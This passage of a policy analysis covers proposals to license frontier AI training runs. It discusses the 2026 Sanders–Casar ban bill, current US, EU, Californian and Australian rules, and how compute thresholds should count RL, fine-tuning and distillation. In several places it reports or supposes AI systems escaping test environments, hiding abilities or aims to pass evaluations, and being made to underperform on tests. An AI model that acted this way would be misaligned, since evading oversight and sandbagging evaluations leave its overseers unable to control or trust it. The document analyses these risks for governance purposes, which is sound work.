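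But that test is of little use before training, when there is no system to examine. Even afterward, a system that hid its abilities might pass. The compute rule allows the bill to act early. The sponsors also list capabilities they regard as steps toward superintelligence, including automating or greatly speeding up AI research. Casar says the bill would ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, and models that deceive people or try to escape human oversight, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Read literally, the rule about escape could apply to the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July.

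News accounts differ on what would happen after the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes federal approval before deployment. Scripps News adds that companies could build advanced AI only under a federal charter, and that regulators would have unrestricted access to their systems, employees and buildings. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models. Together, these accounts suggest a license for the company and an approval for each finished model, but they do not describe a separate decision on each training run. The new department might add one in its rules, since the sponsors want those to cover development as well as deployment.

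Under the bill, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology to be destroyed. Sanders compares these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

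Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, responded to the sponsors' first announcement by calling a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). His objection is strongest against the pause, which has no end date. The pause would last until a department that does not yet exist was fully staffed and had written its rules, and a president or Congress that disliked AI could prolong it by withholding staff or money. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agreed with the sponsors that Congress must act quickly but thought they had overlooked other measures, such as independent organizations that would verify companies' safety practices.

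Casar repeated his call for a ban on November 30, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before training but would not ban or pause development. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticized the outline, and their criticism also applies to licensing. According to Common Dreams, they argue that approving models one by one must fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so companies would carry on as before with official approval. The objection is stronger against licensing before training, when examiners have even less evidence. It does not apply to a regulator that refuses whenever it is unsure, but such a regulator would be enforcing something close to the ban Casar wants.

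Neither version of the bill had left committee by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors would then have to introduce the bill again.

### The law in December 2026

The United States came closest to the first step on Belfield's path in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies had to report current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the training process and the model's parameters, who held the parameters, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters. None of them needed government approval to proceed.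 The Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The European Union's duty to notify the Commission, described earlier, is now the main rule of this kind in force. It has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it. These powers concern the sale of a model in Europe rather than its training.

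California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are the part of the law most relevant to takeover because they concern models that the public may never see. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The law does not require developers to announce a training run or wait for permission to start it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB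 1047, in 2024.

Federal policy has since turned against licensing. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, ruled out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard. It created a voluntary framework for powerful models, which the government identifies through classified tests. Participating companies would give the government access 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but officials shortened the period after the industry objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

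Later that month, without any licensing law, the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so on June 12 it cut off everyone. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, except for some on Mythos 5 that applied to organizations outside the United States. The measure, which Slaughter and May describe as an export control directive, applied to models that Anthropic had already trained and released, so it could not have prevented their creation.

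Australia plans to go further than the American framework. On November 10, 2026, its government announced that it would make safety duties compulsory for companies that want to operate there with the most capable models, and would create a regulator to enforce them. On the same day it published recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website. The duties would require companies to maintain security throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow the standards as they changed. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, or whether it would use a compute threshold. The announcement does not require approval before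 training, although the security duties would apply during a training run.

China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, but its rules exempt research and development that the public cannot use. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement. A company with enough chips can start a training run of any size in any of these jurisdictions without permission from an AI regulator.

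## Setting the compute threshold

A government that wanted to license training runs would first have to decide which ones need a license. Almost every proposal sets the threshold in FLOP, but the numbers are far apart, as the treaty proposals show. Proposals use FLOP because compute has practical advantages over other measures before training. The numbers differ because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a system capable of takeover.

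### What scaling laws predict

Compute is useful as a warning sign because of scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between the resources that go into training and the quality of the resulting model. The usual measure of quality is loss. A language model has a low loss if, averaged over a large amount of text, it gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. In simple form,

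loss ≈ floor + k × C⁻ᵃ

Here C is the training compute, k depends on the model's design and the training method, and a is a small positive number. The floor is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is never perfectly predictable. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted a curve without a floor and estimated that a is about 0.05. On that estimate, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%.

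A lower loss usually brings better performance across a wide range of tasks, and loss falls smoothly enough with added compute for developers to plan around it. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code from models that used 10,000 times less compute.

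As GPT-3's jump in arithmetic suggests, the curve does not predict when a particular skill will appear. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a skill such as breaking into computer networks affects so few of the predictions that a model could acquire it with hardly any change in the average. Heim and Koessler point out that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of those tasks still larger models did better again. Skills such as hacking and long-range planning matter most for takeover, and no scaling law gives the number of FLOP at which either becomes dangerous.

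Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. That is good enough for deciding which runs deserve attention, but a poor basis for concluding that a run is safe.

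### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler still think compute is the best trigger available, mainly because a developer can estimate it in advance and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Larger runs also cost more. They estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, and for 10²⁵ about $7 million, not counting staff or experiments. A high threshold would therefore exempt most universities and small companies.

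Some consider a compute threshold hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. This is true of large cuts in compute, but much less so of small cuts that bring a run just under the threshold. By Kaplan's estimate, cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to just under 10²⁶ would raise the model's loss by only about 1%. Officials should therefore expect some runs to stop just short of the threshold, and should set it well below the run size that worries them.

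Tests of a model's abilities are more closely related to risk than compute is, but officials could not use them to decide on a license before training, because there would be no model to test. The tests can also miss abilities, and a developer could deliberately make a model score badly.

Effective compute adjusts the FLOP count for improvements in methods. If new methods need a ninth of the compute that older ones did to reach the same performance, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ relative to the older methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using this measure for now, though they think companies can use it internally. Researchers have not agreed on which kind of performance to compare. Before training, officials would also have to forecast the adjustment, and they would need to know about methods that companies keep secret.

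Heim and Koessler treat compute as only a first filter, so later tests and risk assessments would determine most of the safety measures. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, but a company should be able to drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

A license can fit this scheme if crossing the threshold only requires a developer to apply, and officials decide the application on other evidence. That evidence is thin before training, though, so compute could easily become the main reason for a refusal. The treaty proposals that ban every run above a certain size contradict Heim and Koessler's advice, because they make compute the only criterion.

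A group of academics who advised California's governor was more skeptical. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, conclude that governments should not rely on training compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first screen. They list five weaknesses:

- Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need vastly different amounts of compute.
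- Better methods may force officials to update the threshold very often.
- Training compute says little about how widely people will use a model, which affects how much harm it can do.
- Developers are shifting compute from training to inference.
- It is difficult to count the compute behind synthetic data, or behind distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another.

Some of these objections matter more than others for preventing a takeover. The number of users matters a great deal for biased hiring software, but very little for a system that escapes from its developer, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, before the company had released the main model involved. The shift to inference is more serious because it could make a model trained with modest compute much more capable. The counting problems are also serious because a developer could get much of the benefit of a larger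 run without appearing to cross the threshold.

Bommasani and his colleagues find thresholds based on tested risks or actual effects more promising in principle, but acknowledge that they have practical problems. They add that a government can hardly impose a duty before anyone can measure its trigger. This favors compute as the trigger for a training license, because tested risks and actual effects can be measured only once a model exists. They advise against using a company's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build very influential models.

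A training license that depended only on a developer's own estimate of its compute could fail the way an earlier AI policy in New York did. Companies decided for themselves whether that policy applied to them, and many concluded that it did not.

### How better methods erode a threshold

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If methods become g times more efficient every year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take

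C₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and that the law requires a license for any run of that size. If methods improve threefold each year, the same system will take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later. If they improve sixfold, it will take about 5 × 10²³. The developer would not need a license in either case, and in neither case would the run reach even the EU's lower threshold.

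The cost would fall even faster, because the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, according to research cited by Heim and Koessler. At that rate, the compute for a system that costs $70 million to train today would cost about $1 million in three years if the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, or about $120,000 if it fell by a factor of six. Many more organizations could then afford to build it.

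The best-known estimate of the rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. The paper compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so the threefold rate is close to the central estimate and the sixfold rate is slightly above the top of the range. After three years, a developer would need about 6 times less compute at the slow end of the range and almost 150 times less at the fast end. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed at the beginning of 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

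The real uncertainty is larger than the interval. Ho and his colleagues tested how well models predicted text, so their results do not directly measure how quickly the compute needed for hacking or long-range planning falls. Their data also end in 2023, and progress may speed up if AI systems do more of the research.

Evidence about the largest models is especially scarce, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim (2025). Their study appears in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series of outside studies for the Commission's research center that do not represent the Commission's views. To find out how much compute one improvement saves, researchers have to train one model with it and another without it, which is prohibitively expensive at that scale. Erben and colleagues also say that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A threshold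 that follows an average rate of improvement could therefore be far too high for a while after a big discovery. They ask whether the authorities could pay for such comparisons, and any government that relied on a compute threshold would have good reason to do so.

### The dispute over Europe's threshold

The EU's threshold has drawn the opposite complaint, that it covers too many models. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in Europe that had officially crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, and outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4. The largest runs have kept growing since then, by four to five times a year on figures cited by Erben and colleagues, who also forecast how many models would be above the threshold at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models, so the forecast is of little use for planning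 a regulator's staff. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the Commission can thoroughly examine only a limited number and older models probably do not pose systemic risks. The Act gives this view some support by defining "high-impact capabilities" in comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP stops matching that definition as the leading models improve.

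The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). But the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so the Commission has to decide when a change is necessary.

Since at least the summer of 2025, the European Commission has been under pressure to decide whether to change its threshold for "systemic" AI models. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who often warns about AI's dangers, supported revising the threshold and letting companies contest their classification. In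 February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* cited an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a change. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

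Setting the threshold too low adds needless expense and inconvenience to a law that mainly requires notification and risk assessment. It would be a bigger problem for a licensing system, because every extra application would delay a run and take up officials' time. Belfield's expectation that licensing would cost little holds only as long as the threshold stays close to the compute used in the largest runs.

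Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because it compounds the effect of better methods. If the Commission raised the figure to 10²⁶ FLOP after three years, and methods had improved threefold each year, a run just below the new threshold would be equivalent to about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the original methods, or 270 times the original threshold. The increase would make sense if experience had shown that models of that capability were manageable, but it would be reckless if the only reason were that too many companies had crossed the old figure.

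### Which kind of threshold would stop the first dangerous system

A government can leave the threshold where it is, raise it, lower it, or tie it to the largest training run to date. Each option holds a different quantity roughly constant.

| Threshold | What stays roughly constant | Main weakness for a training license |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The number in the law | Unlicensed runs become more capable every year |
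| Rising with the largest runs | The number of developers who must apply | Unlicensed runs become more capable faster still |
| Falling as methods improve | The capability that requires a license | More and more small developers must apply |
| Relative, such as a tenth of the largest known run | The distance from the leading developer | It stops moving when the largest runs stop growing |

Heim and Koessler give several reasons why a threshold might rise. Officials may learn that models they had worried about are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself, perhaps with the help of AI. Both are good reasons when the danger is criminals misusing a model, but they are weaker when the danger is takeover, because a system that hid its aims would also appear harmless.

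A relative threshold looks well suited to stopping the first dangerous system, because that system is likely to come from one of the largest runs. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, a smaller developer could train an equally capable system below it only with methods more than ten times as efficient as the leader's. Erben and colleagues discuss this kind of threshold but warn that companies would find it difficult to plan around, and that leading companies might choose what to disclose to influence the number.

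A bigger problem arises once officials start refusing runs. Suppose the largest run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP and officials refuse every proposal to match or exceed it, because they think another run of that size could produce a system capable of takeover. The relative threshold stays at 10²⁶ FLOP. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after a little over two years a developer will be able to train an equivalent system just below the threshold, without a license. If they become six times as efficient each year, this will take about 15 months. A refusal would therefore protect people only for a limited time, and the more successfully officials held back the largest runs, the sooner the relative threshold would stop being useful.

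Lowering the threshold as training methods improve avoids this problem. Erben and colleagues would lower the EU's threshold only as a last resort, partly because doing so could bring many older models under the rules. That objection mostly doesn't apply to a training license, which covers only runs that have not started. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold might need to fall no faster than algorithms improve, and perhaps more slowly, since society may also become better at coping with a given capability.

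The argument from sudden takeover suggests combining a relative threshold with a falling one. Officials could start from M, the compute of the largest run whose model they have examined and judged manageable, and calculate

threshold = M ÷ (m × gᵗ)

where g is the yearly improvement in methods, t is the number of years since that run, and m is a safety margin for gains that developers may find after training. The threshold would rise when officials had examined a larger model and found it manageable, and fall when they had not. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about ten. If M were 10²⁶ FLOP and methods improved threefold a year, the threshold after one year would be about 3 × 10²⁴. ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ would allow for the margin but not for any progress in methods.

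The law could also make the threshold fall automatically unless officials gave public reasons for keeping or raising it. As the Commission's slow response shows, a number that officials must act to change may stay the same for years, and under a licensing law that delay would let developers train increasingly capable systems without a license. If the law assumed too fast a rate of progress, some developers would have to apply unnecessarily until officials corrected the rate. Someone who considers a sudden takeover very unlikely would reasonably object to imposing that burden every year.

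The main difficulty with this design is the number of applicants. Heim and Koessler's figures imply that the chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2 million, which many companies and some universities could afford. They also say that stricter requirements should normally go with higher thresholds, so that they apply to few developers. A license is one of the strictest requirements a government could impose. Supporters could keep the number of applicants small by choosing a smaller margin, but they would then rely more on officials having judged the last large model correctly.

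## Counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the threshold

A threshold in FLOP also depends on which computation the law counts. In 2024 the choice seemed minor. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, and argued that adding the compute used afterward lacked an empirical basis, was unnecessary and would be impractical. They wrote that fine-tuning would change the total only slightly. They were right about its effect on the total, because most developers then used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so leaving out post-training understated a model's compute by about 1%.

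RL has since made post-training much larger. Post-training is also the stage in which a model learns to act, and in which OpenAI's models picked up the habits behind the July 2026 attack. Leaving it out of the threshold is now much harder to defend.

### How much training happens after pre-training

The change began around September 2024, when developers worked out how to use RL on a large scale to train "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Since pre-training was 100 times larger, tripling post-training took only a hundredth as much additional compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new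 methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies with the test.

OpenAI probably took advantage of this with GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks such as coding. Every earlier GPT model had used at least as much compute as the one before it. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't have time for the experiments and data needed to apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller one. A licensing authority that ranked models by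 compute would have worried more about GPT-4.5 than about its more capable successor.

Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Epoch AI did not expect this growth to continue much more than a year past September 2025, because each further increase would soon require a similar increase in the whole training budget.

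*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives some idea of where RL's share might settle. Its researchers fitted a formula to results from small models they had trained, then used it to calculate how a developer should divide a fixed budget between pre-training and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. The largest models have at least a thousand times as many parameters, so these percentages may not apply to them, but the researchers found the upward trend robust.

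They also found that performance changes little if a developer moves somewhat away from the best split between pre-training and RL. This makes a threshold that counts only pre-training easy to get around, because a developer can move compute to RL with little loss in performance. If RL took a quarter of the total, a developer could use 1.33 × 10²⁶ FLOP while staying within a pre-training limit of 10²⁶.

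### What the rules add up

The European Union has the broadest counting method. The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and a recital says this includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", with pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. RL before release clearly counts. The wording is less clear about a developer's RL after release and about training meant to make a model safer rather than more capable.

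California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts compute for both initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. RL counts as a modification because it changes the model's parameters. A developer could argue that the compute used to generate synthetic data falls outside the law, since generating data does not change the parameters. The law's definition may change, because California's Department of Technology must assess by January 1, 2027 whether it still reflects technological developments.

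Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning (RL) and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data, and a license is required above 10²⁶ FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but the developer needs a license only if RL counts. If the developer cuts RL to 1.5 × 10²⁵, it needs a license only if all three amounts count.

| What counts | Total with 3 × 10²⁵ of RL | Total with 1.5 × 10²⁵ of RL |
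|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only (Heim and Koessler) | 8 × 10²⁵, no license | 8 × 10²⁵, no license |
| Pre-training and RL (the likely reading of SB 53) | 1.1 × 10²⁶, license | 9.5 × 10²⁵, no license |
| Pre-training, RL and synthetic data (the EU's method) | 1.2 × 10²⁶, license | 1.05 × 10²⁶, license |

The table applies the EU's method to a higher threshold than the EU uses. This developer would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP during pre-training under any of the three methods.

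A treaty could instead set a separate limit for post-training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, RL and even large searches for good training settings if they update parameters. The proposal caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its general limit. This is the only strict post-training cap among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

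The lower cap exists because 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. Nobody can stop people from using those models, but Scher and his colleagues think governments can stop people from greatly extending them. They say the cap is meant for models that predate the agreement, but their definition of post-training also covers new models, which the cap would tightly limit. If a developer gave RL 20% of a 10²⁴ FLOP budget, the share that suited the smallest models in the 2026 study, RL would use 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the cap.

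Counting all post-training toward the threshold could discourage safety training. Developers use post-training partly to make models refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions, and a company close to the threshold might cut back on that work to avoid applying for a license. The risk seems modest where safety training takes less than 1% of the compute, but it grows as developers use more RL for safety. Exempting safety training would encourage companies to label ordinary RL as safety work, so it is better to set the threshold well below the compute used in the runs that cause concern.

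### Measuring compute during RL

Compute is harder to measure for RL than for pre-training. In each round of RL, the model generates attempts, a grader, which may be a second model, scores them, and the software then adjusts the model's parameters. Only the last step changes the model. The first two are inference, so a developer that wanted a lower total could claim that they are not training.

At least one developer has counted the compute used for grading during reinforcement learning (RL). *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, uses the hardware-based calculation in the European Commission's guidelines. Its developers ran grading models on 32 extra Nvidia B200 chips throughout each stage of RL and added those chips to the total as a separate block of hardware.

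The developers also reported utilization, or how efficiently the chips worked, for their smaller model. It was 85% during further pre-training, with a spread of about 1 percentage point. In two stages of RL it was 35% and 56%, with spreads of 16.5 and 19.3 points. Those RL spreads are 47% and 34% of the figures themselves, both above the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows for a whole estimate. The developers then had to use these uncertain figures to estimate the compute for their larger model.

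In the worked example, an error of 47% in the RL figure would put RL between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Pre-training and RL together would then total between 9.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so nobody could be sure whether the developer needed a license. A chip at 35% utilization also performs about 40% as many operations per hour as one at 85%. A company that moves its chips from pre-training to RL therefore adds less to its FLOP total for the same money, which is another reason for an authority to ask for chip-hours as well as FLOP.

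Most training compute totals leave out experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or the final training of released models. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including training, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a smaller training total than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it probably took more compute to develop if experiments are counted.

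### Training another company's model further

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it further. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could use this to avoid a threshold, by fine-tuning an existing model so that the original training and the fine-tuning each use less compute than the threshold but together exceed it. President Biden's executive order left unclear whether the fine-tuning would count, and SB 1047 would have counted it only for models already above 10²⁶ operations. It probably counts under the EU AI Act, though Pistillo and Villalobos note that the Act does not make clear whether very small amounts do.

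Counting every small change would be unworkable. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Ordinary fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute that went into pre-training. Regulators therefore need to say how much further training makes a company responsible for a model it has modified.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company takes on the duties of a model's provider if its modifications use more than one third of the original model's training compute. This rule spares small companies, but it is lenient toward large ones. A company could add almost 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL to a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train without becoming its provider. A new model trained with that much compute would be at almost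 three times the EU's threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose 15%, whether the developer does the fine-tuning all at once or in installments. For the same model, that would be 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They arrive at the figure by asking how much extra compute produces an improvement too large to be chance. In the data from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study of scaling laws, a model's loss varies by about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%. With an exponent of 0.15 in the scaling law, the extra compute is

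0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up. The answer depends heavily on the exponent. With the 0.05 that Kaplan and his colleagues estimated in 2020, the same calculation gives about 50%.

A more serious problem is that these scaling laws describe pre-training, whereas RL can improve particular skills far more than its compute would suggest. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training that used a tenth of the pre-training compute was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training. If another company did that RL on a downloaded model, it would stay below both the 15% and one-third thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. They defend 15% partly on practical grounds, because for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, further training at that level would cost more than $15 million, which only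 large organizations could pay. That is a sensible reason to exempt hobbyists, but it doesn't make the exempted training safe. A license meant to prevent takeover should set a much lower fraction for RL than for ordinary fine-tuning.

### When an RL run begins

Licensing a training run before it starts requires an identifiable start. Developers plan the start of a large pre-training run months ahead, but reinforcement learning may have no comparable starting point. Engineers can keep training a model for months after pre-training, adding new tasks as they build them, while customers use an earlier version.

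Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs no license under a threshold of 10²⁶, and then uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month on RL. The total passes 10²⁶ in the fourth month, though the work is no different from the third month's. Under a rule like the EU's, the developer only has to notify the Commission in time. SB 53 applies to companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, and a company that crosses the threshold late can begin to comply then. But a licensing authority that first heard of the model in the fourth month could only halt further training, and would be too late to prevent the model from existing.

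One remedy is to license a total amount of compute for each model before pre-training, including all later RL and synthetic data. The developer would need new permission to exceed it. A total is simple to write into a license, but developers cannot forecast RL compute nearly as well as pre-training compute, so they would probably ask for much more than they expected to use. The authority would then be approving a large amount of RL before anyone had decided which tasks the model would be trained on.

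Scher and his colleagues would require approval for each post-training run above 10²² FLOP. The developer would first hand over all its training code and data and an estimate of total compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China would check that the code used only permitted techniques, and both sides would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body would also agree in advance to some small changes the developer could make during the run. This process would suit a run with fixed data, but in RL the tasks are the data, and engineers often keep writing them after training begins. The developer would have to keep going back to the inspectors, or the list of permitted changes would have to be very long.

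Their draft could also let developers avoid the caps by splitting up the work, because the caps apply to a run and the draft does not say whether successive runs on the same model add up. Twelve rounds of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would together exceed the post-training cap of 10²³, although none of them alone would need approval. The treaty would need a rule that adds them together.

A running total avoids having to decide when a run begins. The authority would record the compute used since it last examined the model, and RL would have to stop for another review when that total reached a set fraction of the original compute. With Pistillo and Villalobos's 15%, the developer in the example would reach that point after two months, well before the total passed 10²⁶. Examiners could then test an actual model. For this to work, the running total would have to apply to models somewhat below the threshold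 as well as above it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend something similar for independent audits of AI companies. They warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their models so often. They would therefore state the conditions each finding depends on and withdraw the finding automatically when one no longer held. They would also combine periodic examinations, reviews after major changes, and continuous automated monitoring. A license could likewise expire if the developer did more RL than it had declared, or added a kind of task it had not declared, such as hacking.

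Running totals seem the best of these arrangements for RL, but they still let a model improve between reviews. If a tenth of the original compute can sometimes improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training, an interval of 15% is too wide. Reviews frequent enough to catch such gains would considerably burden the developer, but with longer intervals, nobody outside the company would know what the model had learned since the last review.

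### Distillation and model expansion

A developer can also transfer ability from one model to another without repeating the compute that produced it. In distillation, a "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Kickstarting also uses teachers, but the student can go on to surpass them. Reincarnation speeds up RL by reusing earlier agents. Model expansion starts a larger model from the parameters of a smaller one and adds new, untrained parts.

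Pistillo and Villalobos classify distillation, kickstarting and reincarnation as model reuse. They propose lower thresholds for developers who use any of these techniques and would also count unusually heavy inference compute.

| Technique | Saving in compute | 10²⁶ threshold becomes | 10²⁵ threshold becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reuse | up to about 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Model expansion | about half | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
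| Model expansion, cautious version | 76% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

The evidence for these numbers is thin, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that it comes from experiments not designed to measure the savings. Several of their distillation examples concern the size of the student model. TinyBERT, for instance, was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. But a smaller student may also be weaker, so its size does not show how much compute distillation saves at equal ability. Where they compare models of equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

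The tenfold figure has better support from a kickstarting experiment, in which a student agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. But the experiment used RL agents, and the result may not apply to language models.

The range for model expansion has a similar weakness. The cautious version uses the 76% figure, which comes from an image-recognition model. In the same study, the savings for two language models were 39% and 60%, and other studies of language models found between about 20% and 55%. The figure of about half is therefore reasonable for language models of the sizes studied, which were tiny by current standards.

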